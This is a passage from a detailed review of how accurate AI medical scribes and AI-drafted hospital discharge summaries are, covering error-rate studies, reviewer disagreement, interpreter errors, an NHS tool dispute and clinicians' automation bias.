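| The patient's maternal grandmother had breast cancer | The patient's mother had it | Doctors overestimate the inherited risk |
| The knees were swollen and red | The patient denied swelling and redness | Doctors miss an infected or inflamed joint |
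| Sudden weight gain was a reason to call urgently | It was a reason to book a routine appointment | Treatment for worsening heart failure comes late |
| The patient recalled an HbA1c (average blood sugar) of about 7.7% | 7.0% | Diabetes looks better controlled than it is |

### Why published error rates disagree

To test how much their own strictness mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the possible errors again, from a sample of 115 notes, with a more lenient instruction. The model had first been told to reject any possible error it could defensibly reject, and to reject when in doubt. This time it was told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

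| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 as tiebreaker (the main audit) | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could therefore support a headline of "one in four", "more than half" or "nearly all". Both instructions are reasonable. The strict one estimates how many drafts contain an error that is hard to dispute, and the lenient one estimates how many need some correction, which is closer to what determines a doctor's editing time.

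Clinicians' own standards seem closer to the lenient standard, since the clinician who saw each of the 13 rejected errors considered it genuine. One came from a consultation about a rash that faded under pressure. The clinician had explained the warning signs of meningitis, including a rash that does not fade, and the note recorded that sign as something the clinician had observed. Most doctors would want that corrected. The true share of drafts with an error worth correcting is therefore probably well above 31.3%, though 13 examples are far too few to say by how much.

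Human review doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's research team that reduced the share of notes flagged for fabrications from 35.2% to 9.1% just by counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

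The standard also affects which errors look most common. Omissions made up 54% and 83% of the errors in the two products that Biro and colleagues tested, and 76% and 86% in two other audits, but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' count. The lower share does not show that scribes omit less, because omissions are harder to confirm. A reviewer can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The strict reviewers confirmed 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were facts recorded elsewhere in the note, where a doctor who reads only the medication list could miss them.

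Other auditors use a much lower threshold for what counts as an omission. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* tested seven scribes on eight simulated consultations between August 2024 and January 2025, and counted clinical details that came up in the conversation but were missing from the summary. By that definition, even a good summary will always have omissions, because it leaves out some details on purpose.

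The results are closer when studies count the notes that contain errors instead of the errors themselves. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI drafts from July and August 2024 and reported omissions in 18%. The two methods have little else in common, so the similar rates could be a coincidence.

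### How a low rate per sentence becomes a high rate per note

Vendors and reviewers often cite much lower figures from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes. They found fabrications in 1.47% of these sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

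But a note has many sentences. These had 29 on average, so 1.47% of sentences works out at 0.42 fabrications per note. If each sentence had the same independent chance of containing one, the share of notes with at least one would be:

*1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%*

The omission rate is even more misleading, because its denominator includes every sentence spoken, even greetings and small talk. A transcript had about 110 sentences, so a rate of 3.45% means about 3.8 omissions per note. The doctors classed 44% of the fabrications and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is roughly one major fabrication in every five notes and two major omissions in every three.

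In reality errors cluster, so fewer than 35% of the notes probably had a fabrication. Much of the clustering was due to the study's design. The 450 notes came from 18 experiments with different instructions or workflows, each on 25 consultations, and a single failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 fabrications. The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad versions of a system and doesn't describe any product a hospital could buy. Asgari and colleagues used a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is long out of date. Most of them worked for Tortus AI, a London company that sells an ambient scribe. They paid the doctors £5 per note, which doesn't encourage slow reading, but two doctors checked every note and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

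The comparisons between versions are more useful than the average. One revision asked for a SOAP note and told the model to include important negative findings, preserve quantities, state whether the patient had drug allergies, and write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a condition's status. It also removed a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major fabrications from four to one. The drop in fabrications could easily be chance. The team also kept testing on the same consultations, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

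Even changes that seem sensible can make an AI scribe's notes worse, which is a good reason to test every change. In the failed experiment, the model had to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. Major fabrications rose from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47 compared with the previous version.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer major errors than people do. They compared their results with earlier research, which found an average of at least one error and four omissions in human-written notes. The comparison is weak because that research used different reviewers and different definitions of an error.

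### Do people write better notes?

A fair comparison of AI and human notes needs the same reviewers to grade both without knowing which is which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) did this for 97 real outpatient visits from October 2024. The AI notes came from a scribe called Suki, and all the authors had ties to its maker. Specialists who had not been at the visits wrote the human notes from the recordings.

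The reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. The difference of 11 percentage points is a better estimate of what the scribe added than the full 31%, at least by these reviewers' standard. They rated the AI notes as more thorough (4.22 against 3.80 out of 5) but much less concise (3.72 against 4.40) and slightly less accurate. They preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the doctor's in 39%. The results varied greatly between specialties, perhaps because a single doctor wrote all the human notes in each one. In obstetrics and gynaecology, one reviewer preferred the human note 88% of the time.

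Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration found a much clearer advantage for people. They gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 reviewers graded the notes without knowing which ones AI had written, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a back pain visit recorded with background noise, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, as Epocrates reports. The AI scores are averages over all 11 products, and the researchers' contracts barred them from interpreting results for individual vendors, so a hospital can't tell from these results whether the best scribe came close to the clinicians.

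By contrast, AI notes scored higher overall in a smaller study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from an outpatient service. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, though the clinicians' notes were again slightly more accurate.

Differences in how the human notes were written may explain much of the disagreement. Reddy's clinicians wrote theirs for a study, away from the pressure of a clinic. The 18 clinicians' notes in the smaller study reflected ordinary practice, where notes leave out a lot. O'Kane and colleagues cite nursing research in which 50.5% of the patient problems raised in conversation were never recorded. An AI scribe probably looks worse when compared with carefully written notes than with the rushed notes it would replace.

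Working from recordings also puts people at a disadvantage, because a doctor in the room can note a limp or a swollen ankle that nobody mentions. A scribe that only hears the visit can't, and neither can a clinician who only has the audio. Neither Palm's comparison nor Reddy's measures the advantage of being in the room.

All these scores come from versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, a questionnaire on which reviewers rate qualities such as accuracy and organisation. Its reliability is doubtful. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency notes had a correlation of 0.07. Small gaps, such as Palm's overall 4.25 for doctors and 4.20 for the scribe, are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though the gap of 23.5 points on a noisy recording is harder to dismiss.

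### Noise, accents and interpreters

Reddy's recordings included two with accented speakers, one with background noise and one in which both people spoke through masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the gaps between human and AI notes were widest for the noisy and masked recordings. With only one recording of each, the study can't separate the effect of the sound from that of the medical problem, but a wider gap is what one would expect from poor sound.

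O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognisers also make more mistakes with non-native English speakers, and more with Black patients than with white patients, though the size of that gap depends on the system. Researchers usually measure transcription errors with the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The best commercial product in the orthodontic dictation test had a rate of 5.4%. At that rate, a 15-minute consultation of 2,250 words would contain about 120 errors.

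Most of those would be harmless, but an average rate doesn't show which words are wrong. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, found persistent mistakes in drug names, measurements, negations and left and right. It also reports that speech recognition systems missed or mistranscribed more than 94% of the short sounds that people use for yes and no.

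A language model can sometimes correct a misheard word from context, but it can also turn one into a plausible but wrong sentence, so a higher word error rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors in the note. Fox and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that working from audio adds errors. Scribe A, which received transcripts, had errors in 21.3% of its notes, while B and C, which worked from audio, had them in 40.4% and 42.3%. The products differ in other ways, so the audio may explain only part of the gap.

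Extra people in the room can cause errors even when the sound is clear. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested six products used in Canadian primary care and found that side conversations and additional speakers affected accuracy. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described one draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient and another that included a discussion of chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come in to talk about someone else.

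AI scribes can also copy an interpreter's mistakes into the note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. In August 2025 they played the recordings to two scribes, one with explicit support for Spanish and one that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scribe with Spanish support repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes, and the GPT-4o scribe repeated 12. In ten of the 20 mistakes, the interpreter misreported the patient's words. The scribe with Spanish support repeated eight of these and the GPT-4o scribe repeated all ten, although the original Spanish was on the recording. The scribe with Spanish support did record a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out.

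These scribes could also make an interpreter's mistakes worse. One patient said that they didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in one ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one note then stated that the patient had "no other hearing problems". In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied having either.

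Sometimes the note was correct even though the patient had been given the wrong information. In one case, a clinician recommended two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote six, so Rabotin and colleagues reasonably counted this as an error that did not carry over into the notes. But the patient would take 50% more than the doctor intended, and nobody reading the note could tell.

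## Are discharge summaries drafted from the record any safer?

In the largest blinded comparison so far, doctors were more willing to sign discharge summaries drafted by a language model than ones written by other doctors. But omissions are still common, and they are harder to spot than in a visit note, because the doctor who signs the summary may have seen little of the hospital stay.

A scribe's draft covers one conversation that the doctor took part in, whereas a discharge summary covers days or weeks of notes by many people. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) built a drafting system at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, and tried it on patients who had stayed an average of 15 days. Some patients' notes exceeded the 128,000 tokens (very roughly 90,000 words)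 that the model could take in at once, which is more than a doctor with a full ward can read before signing the summary. The team had to split these notes into five pieces and have the model remove repetitions before it could write a draft.

The family doctor who receives the summary usually can't check it against the ward notes either.

### Ten weeks at Stanford

The most detailed evidence from live use comes from a small pilot described in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. Stanford researchers built MedAgentBrief, a tool that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tried it on a 24-bed unit in California from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Every night it drafted a summary of each patient's stay so far. The patient's doctor received the draft by email the next morning and could use, edit or ignore it.

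In the tool described in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the model first drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note (a doctor's daily entry on the patient). It then goes through the other progress notes in date order, adds what seems important, and tags each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it checks for unsupported claims, and the software turns the tags into source links, which connect a sentence in the draft to the passage that supports it.

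During the pilot, the unit's 11 senior doctors discharged 384 patients and used the AI text for 219 (57%). They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in two. They judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm, even if left unedited. Eleven could have caused mild harm, though the doctors thought this unlikely for nine, and they judged that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

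That last draft stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have mistaken the tablets for the end of the treatment and stopped them too early. Two independent investigators judged that the draft posed no risk, so the severity of the pilot's worst case is open to dispute.

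The doctors commented on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't. If they ignored the worst drafts, the reported error rates are too low. The researchers also learned of omissions from the reviewing physicians, so any that a physician missed would not appear in the count. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers' reassurance that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but this covers only the omissions that physicians found. The 25% omission rate is best read as a minimum for the drafts that got feedback.

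Many of the omissions had simple causes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Some of the missing events happened after the overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes that the model read. A designer could fix much of this by redrafting the summary at discharge and including those results. Other omissions involved judgement. For example, one draft named only one diagnosis when the doctors were still considering two.

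The doctors believed that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary. But according to the electronic record's logs, of the seven doctors with data from before the pilot, five became faster, by at most 2.9 minutes, and two became slower. The researchers think that revising a draft feels like less effort than writing one, which fits the evidence on scribes. Another possible reason is that the logs covered only time spent in the discharge summary, and a doctor also has to read the notes first. April Liang, one of the researchers, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes, while the baseline in the logs was 10.7 minutes. If the draft spared doctors some of that reading, they saved more time than the logs recorded.

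Average exhaustion scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but only ten doctors answered both surveys, and two of them scored worse the second time. The hospital kept the tool for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar product from its electronic record supplier. The pilot's results may not apply to the replacement.

### Are doctors' own summaries better?

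The pilot had no human-written summaries for comparison. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) provides an earlier benchmark, based on 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, from 2019 to 2022. Twenty-two senior doctors rated the original physician-written narratives and new ones by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, without knowing which were which, and had no clear preference. But the model's narratives contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the originals. A typical error was about equally harmful in both, so the model's narratives scored worse for total potential harm (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7) mainly because they had more errors.

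*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a New York University study, measured how much editing AI-drafted and physician-written summaries needed to approach a set standard of quality. Doctors changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physician-written text. The AI drafts again contained more fabrications. Some of the researchers work for Epic, the record vendor.

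Kathleen Goldsmith and colleagues at Imperial then ran a much larger comparison of 1,294 hospital stays from September 2022 to September 2023. According to Imperial College London, GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, wrote the summaries for half the stays, and the other half kept the summaries a clinician had written at the time. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries rated them without knowing the source. The harm scores come from Yesil (2026), *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*.

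| Doctors' ratings | AI summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor edits or none | 92% | 70% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

These are strong results for an inexpensive model, but the first row alone understates the risk. Only about 8% of the AI summaries were unfit to sign, yet more than a quarter had a harm score of 3 or more for the plan. So at least 18% had a harm score that high even though a doctor was willing to sign them after minor edits. Those edits could remove the serious errors, but only if the doctor noticed them.

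The doctors in the study were reviewing old cases, and no patient went home with an AI summary, although Yesil's headline calls it a trial. The median stay was only three days. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the clinicians, because the reviewers judged each summary against the record, and a true fact that a doctor remembered but had never entered there could look like an error.

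The Californian and London results may differ because of the models, the instructions or the people who wrote the human summaries. At Imperial, doctors in their first two years after medical school routinely write discharge summaries. Reviewers also disagree about the summaries, as they do about visit notes. In the tests of AI discharge summaries at University College London described in Ellershaw's *Integrating LLMs into NHS*, reviewers agreed with each other only 59% of the time. Ellershaw considers real discharge summaries a "silver" standard at best, so a model that matches them may still leave out important information.

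### What the record doesn't contain

The smaller Imperial study by Carenzo and colleagues is useful mainly because it shows that some of what belongs in a discharge summary isn't in the notes. The team used a GPT-4 model from November 2023 inside a secure data environment, a closed system where researchers can use patient records without taking them out. Four junior doctors chose 52 patients they had treated in 2023, and the team held back nine of these for the final test. The doctors would have signed three of the nine summaries unchanged and five after minor changes, but nine cases are far too few for a reliable approval rate.

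In three of those nine cases, however, the reviewing doctor said they would need to ask the treating team because the notes didn't contain enough information. Carenzo and colleagues cite research by Ando and colleagues, who found that 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the electronic record, including up to 11% from the doctor's memory. For example, a specialist might give advice by phone that nobody writes down. Doctors also rarely record finishing a task, so the model has to infer which jobs remain for the family doctor. Sometimes the notes contained two conflicting plans, for instance from the kidney and heart teams, and the model had trouble combining them.

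These problems mostly affect the plan, the part the next doctor acts on. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, with inaccuracies and fabrications most common in the plan sections. A better model might write "not recorded" more often, but it couldn't recover the details of a phone call that nobody documented.

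Choosing which notes to give the model is difficult too. After the first round, Carenzo and colleagues removed some nursing notes and other documents that the doctors considered less useful, changed their instructions to the model, and added the answer "yes, with minor changes" to the form. The share of summaries that doctors refused to sign then fell from 47% to 18%, while the share of plain "yes" answers barely moved, from 53% to 54%. Readability did improve a lot, so removing notes may help, but this study can't show whether it also removed facts that mattered.

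Missing inputs caused trouble in a related project at Guy's and St Thomas' in London. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, tested software from their own company, Careology, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It summarised what cancer patients had entered in an app at home, such as symptoms, weight, medicines and mood, rather than the hospital record. Nineteen participants, among them cancer nurses and physiotherapists, rated the summaries, and most ratings were positive. Some reported dosing errors, but the model had never received the medication information they expected to see. Others complained of outdated information because the summaries didn't make clear which dates they covered.

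Ahmad and colleagues also used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, to evaluate 103 summaries. It gave 23 of them less than full marks for faithfulness to the source. Some had broken a formatting rule requiring the patient's name in every sentence. More worryingly, others described a completed chemotherapy appointment as upcoming, or symptoms as improving without enough evidence. The company responded by showing the source data beside each summary, which should make such mistakes easier to catch.

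### Errors inherited from earlier notes

A summary can match the record perfectly and still be wrong if the record is wrong. For example, a doctor might enter another patient's penicillin allergy in an admission note. Doctors often copy text from one day's note into the next, which Small and colleagues also discuss as a cause of poorer notes. After a week, the allergy could be in seven signed notes. A model drafting the discharge summary would probably include it, and the source link would lead to a real note.

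If the notes wrongly say that a patient can't take penicillin, a draft that repeats the error isn't a fabrication, because the source supports it. The 2% fabrication rate at Stanford therefore wouldn't include it, and a doctor would report it as an inaccuracy only if they happened to know that the patient could take penicillin. Checking a draft against the notes is a good way to find mistakes that the model introduced, but not mistakes that were already in the notes. To find those, somebody has to ask the patient or look at an independent source, such as the original laboratory result.

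The model's own mistakes can become part of the record in the same way. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as severe when it was moderate according to the notes. A surgeon might replace a severely narrowed valve, but a moderately narrowed one often needs only monitoring. If a doctor had copied "severe" into a signed letter, the next summary could have cited that letter as evidence. The Brussels chatbot described earlier reads discharge letters from other hospitals, so an error like this could also spread between hospitals.

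Hospitals could reduce the danger by labelling text that began as an AI draft. Software that writes a later summary could then give that text less weight and go back to the original ultrasound report for the valve measurement.

### The dispute over the NHS tool

British doctors have asked for this kind of labelling in a dispute over the discharge tool at Chelsea and Westminster. NHS England wants to offer the tool nationally through the Federated Data Platform, which connects data from different parts of the health service and runs on software from the American company Palantir. The tool uses models including Claude and ChatGPT, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, and NHS England is its legal manufacturer.

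The platform's advisory group discussed the tool in September 2025. The minutes, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025), record concerns including the loss of information. Members cited a policy of the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), that AI-generated records should be clearly identifiable. A family doctor was concerned that the tool counted as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category. The chair warned of "the potential for corners to be cut" when staff are under pressure. The developers replied that the tool supports clinical judgement and has several validation steps, and that they were exploring ways to make the AI's involvement traceable.

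This did not satisfy the doctors' organisations. In Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the Royal College of GPs asked for an independent safety evaluation before any wider rollout, with tests in high-pressure settings and full publication of the results. The BMA was still concerned about the speed of the rollout, even with human sign-off as the final step. Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) reported that, by the end of that March, an internal memo had set out plans to expand AI tools on the platform, including support for discharge.

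When the advisory group returned to the subject in April, the BMA questioned whether a general-purpose language model was suitable for this work, according to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026). The office of the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of patient data, feared that clinicians would check less as they got used to the tool. The developers acknowledged this risk and plan to audit samples and add controls where short review times or editing habits suggest unsafe use. The hospital reported time savings of 30–40%, better summaries and no safety problems so far. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, thought it riskier for doctors to use AI tools outside the NHS's control.

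The BMA's objection to general-purpose models looks weak after the Imperial results, since GPT-4o mini is a general-purpose model. The request for an independent evaluation is much stronger. NHS England makes the tool and plans its expansion, and NHS England's own regulatory team confirmed the tool's device class after discussion with the medicines and devices regulator. The hospital's claims rest on audits and a performance study, but the minutes give no figures beyond the time saving.

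The official accounts are also hard to reconcile. In April the developers said the device class had been confirmed in January 2025, but in September 2025 they had described discussions about it as ongoing. According to the April minutes, the data protection assessment had to wait until the tool reached its pilot stage, but Chelsea and Westminster had been using it since August 2025. There may be innocent explanations, such as a distinction between early testing and a formal pilot, but NHS England should explain the discrepancies before asking other hospitals to rely on the tool.

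The tool leaves three parts of the summary to the doctor: the explanation of medication changes, what staff told the patient in person, and advice on when to seek help. This design decision deserves more credit than it got in the dispute. The notes often contain little about these points, so the model would have to guess. Leaving them blank saves less time, but it probably prevents some of the more dangerous errors.

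### The anaemia nobody mentioned

People forget things too, especially at the end of a long shift or when they take over a patient on the last day. Liang found the Stanford drafts most useful for complicated patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia (a shortage of red blood cells or haemoglobin), which the family doctor needed to know about but a doctor concentrating on the main illness could easily have left out. Liang recalled that she "didn't save too much time" but that the draft showed her things she hadn't been fully aware of.

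This is a plausible advantage of a model that goes through every progress note, and it may help explain why the Imperial reviewers rated the AI summaries as more complete. A doctor can check a reminder like this in seconds by looking up the blood result. Finding a problem that the draft had left out would take much longer. In the smaller Imperial study, reviewing one summary against the notes and filling in the form took about ten minutes, roughly the time it took to write a summary without AI in the Stanford logs.

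## Do clinicians catch the errors before they sign?

Clinicians catch some errors, but probably fewer than hospitals assume. In the most direct experiment, family doctors missed the error in about two-thirds of the drafts that contained a significant one. In a study of real notes, doctors removed about half of the clinically significant errors before signing.

### Four bad drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues, who also tested the two commercial scribes described earlier, published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 simulated portal messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. They could edit the reply before "sending" it. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error.

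Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

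According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician dealt with all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited the draft and still left the error in. Edits in a hospital's audit log are therefore not proof that physicians checked the drafts carefully.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy.

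With 20 physicians and four errors, the true miss rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The setting was also artificial, so the physicians may have checked less because no patient was waiting, or more because researchers were watching. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If they are right, doctors would miss an even larger share of errors in a system whose drafts are wrong less often than the study's four in 18.

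A comparison using real AI notes also suggests that clinicians miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 vendor preprint by Bergman and colleagues in which unaided clinicians found an error in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found one in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But it may have been too strict, and Fox and colleagues' own test showed that a small change in such a reviewer's instructions can change the count enormously.

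### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

Some published evidence on human review looks much more encouraging. O'Kane and colleagues report that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, and they come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). That study covered 217 documents that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016 using Nuance's Dragon Medical 360 | eScription. It did not involve a large language model, and a professional transcriptionist corrected every document before the doctor saw it.

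| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 63.6% | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor's sign-off | 7.8% | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors then removed 20 of the remaining 41, or about half. The doctors' result is the relevant one for hospitals that buy an AI scribe, because few of them also pay for a transcriptionist. The doctors removed only 29% of all the errors left in the text, so they were better at catching the clinically significant ones.

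Half could be too high an estimate for an AI scribe's draft, because these doctors were reading notes they had dictated themselves. It could also be too low, because the transcriptionists had already corrected the easy mistakes. One doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist didn't restore it, and the doctor signed a note that listed the drug as a regular dose around the clock.

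Clinicians can't be expected to catch nearly every error. Zhou and colleagues had two trained annotators independently mark errors in a sample of 33 notes, comparing each note with an exact transcript of the dictation. Each annotator missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, for longer in diagnosis than in paperwork. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a much-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 out of 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,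 the figures were about 82% and 46%. Because these figures only compare right and wrong suggestions, they don't show how the same readers would have done without any.

Doctors trained in AI also follow wrong advice from language models. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got sound suggestions from it, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

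Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light from three other language models. This group scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. These cues may have made the doctors think harder, in which case they already knew enough to reject some of the bad advice. The doctors may also have simply followed the traffic light, which would help only when it was right.

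Neither trial had a group without AI, so neither can show whether a wrong suggestion is worse than no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support made a right decision about ten times more likely, but participants were much less accurate with incorrect support than without AI.

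However, doctors don't accept everything a model suggests. In another trial that Sánchez covers, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must have ignored, or failed to obtain, a lot of good advice. Doctors seem to have difficulty telling good output from bad, and a hospital won't solve that just by asking staff to be more sceptical.

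All these experiments tested diagnosis, where the doctor doesn't know the answer in advance. A doctor who proofreads a visit note has just had the conversation and only has to check the text against it. This should be easier, and there is no reason to expect a drop as steep as the radiologists'. Experience and training probably still reduce the bias without removing it, and people probably still defer to the machine more when its output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports. A junior doctor who signs a discharge summary for a patient they met that morning can't check it against their own memory, so the diagnostic experiments are more relevant to them. Checking replies to patients combines proofreading and diagnosis, because spotting ketoacidosis in a parent's message is a diagnosis.

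### Why errors survive a reading

Older dictation software often made obvious mistakes. Zhou and colleagues list "cereal" for "serial", and "layman will try therapy" for treatment with the drug lamotrigine. A reader notices such phrases and goes back to fix them. A language model writes grammatical sentences in the usual style of a medical note even when they are wrong, so doctors lose a cue they may not know they were using.

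In *The double-edged sword*, Dawood (2025), a GP trainee in London, describes catching an error in an AI scribe's draft. The draft recorded that Dawood had prescribed Prozac and told the patient to continue it, but nobody had mentioned Prozac in the consultation, and it wasn't in the scribe's own transcript. The sentence looked normal, so only someone who remembered the consultation or checked the transcript could tell that it was false.

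Omissions should be even harder to notice than false statements. A doctor can look for false statements by checking each sentence of the draft, but finding omissions requires searching the source for important facts missing from the draft, and the source is usually much longer. The notes that Asgari and colleagues tested had about 29 sentences, while the transcripts had about 110.

*CARE* (2026), a paper on software that flags likely mistakes in medical summaries, gives some idea of how long this takes. Three clinicians read source documents alongside AI summaries, marked important sentences that were missing, and edited the text. Without the software, they spent 8.4 seconds per source sentence. At that pace, a 110-sentence transcript would take more than 15 minutes, about as long as the consultation itself. The estimate is rough because it comes from three people working on benchmark documents,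 but searching for omissions probably takes longer than just reading the transcript, which would already take more time than a scribe saves.

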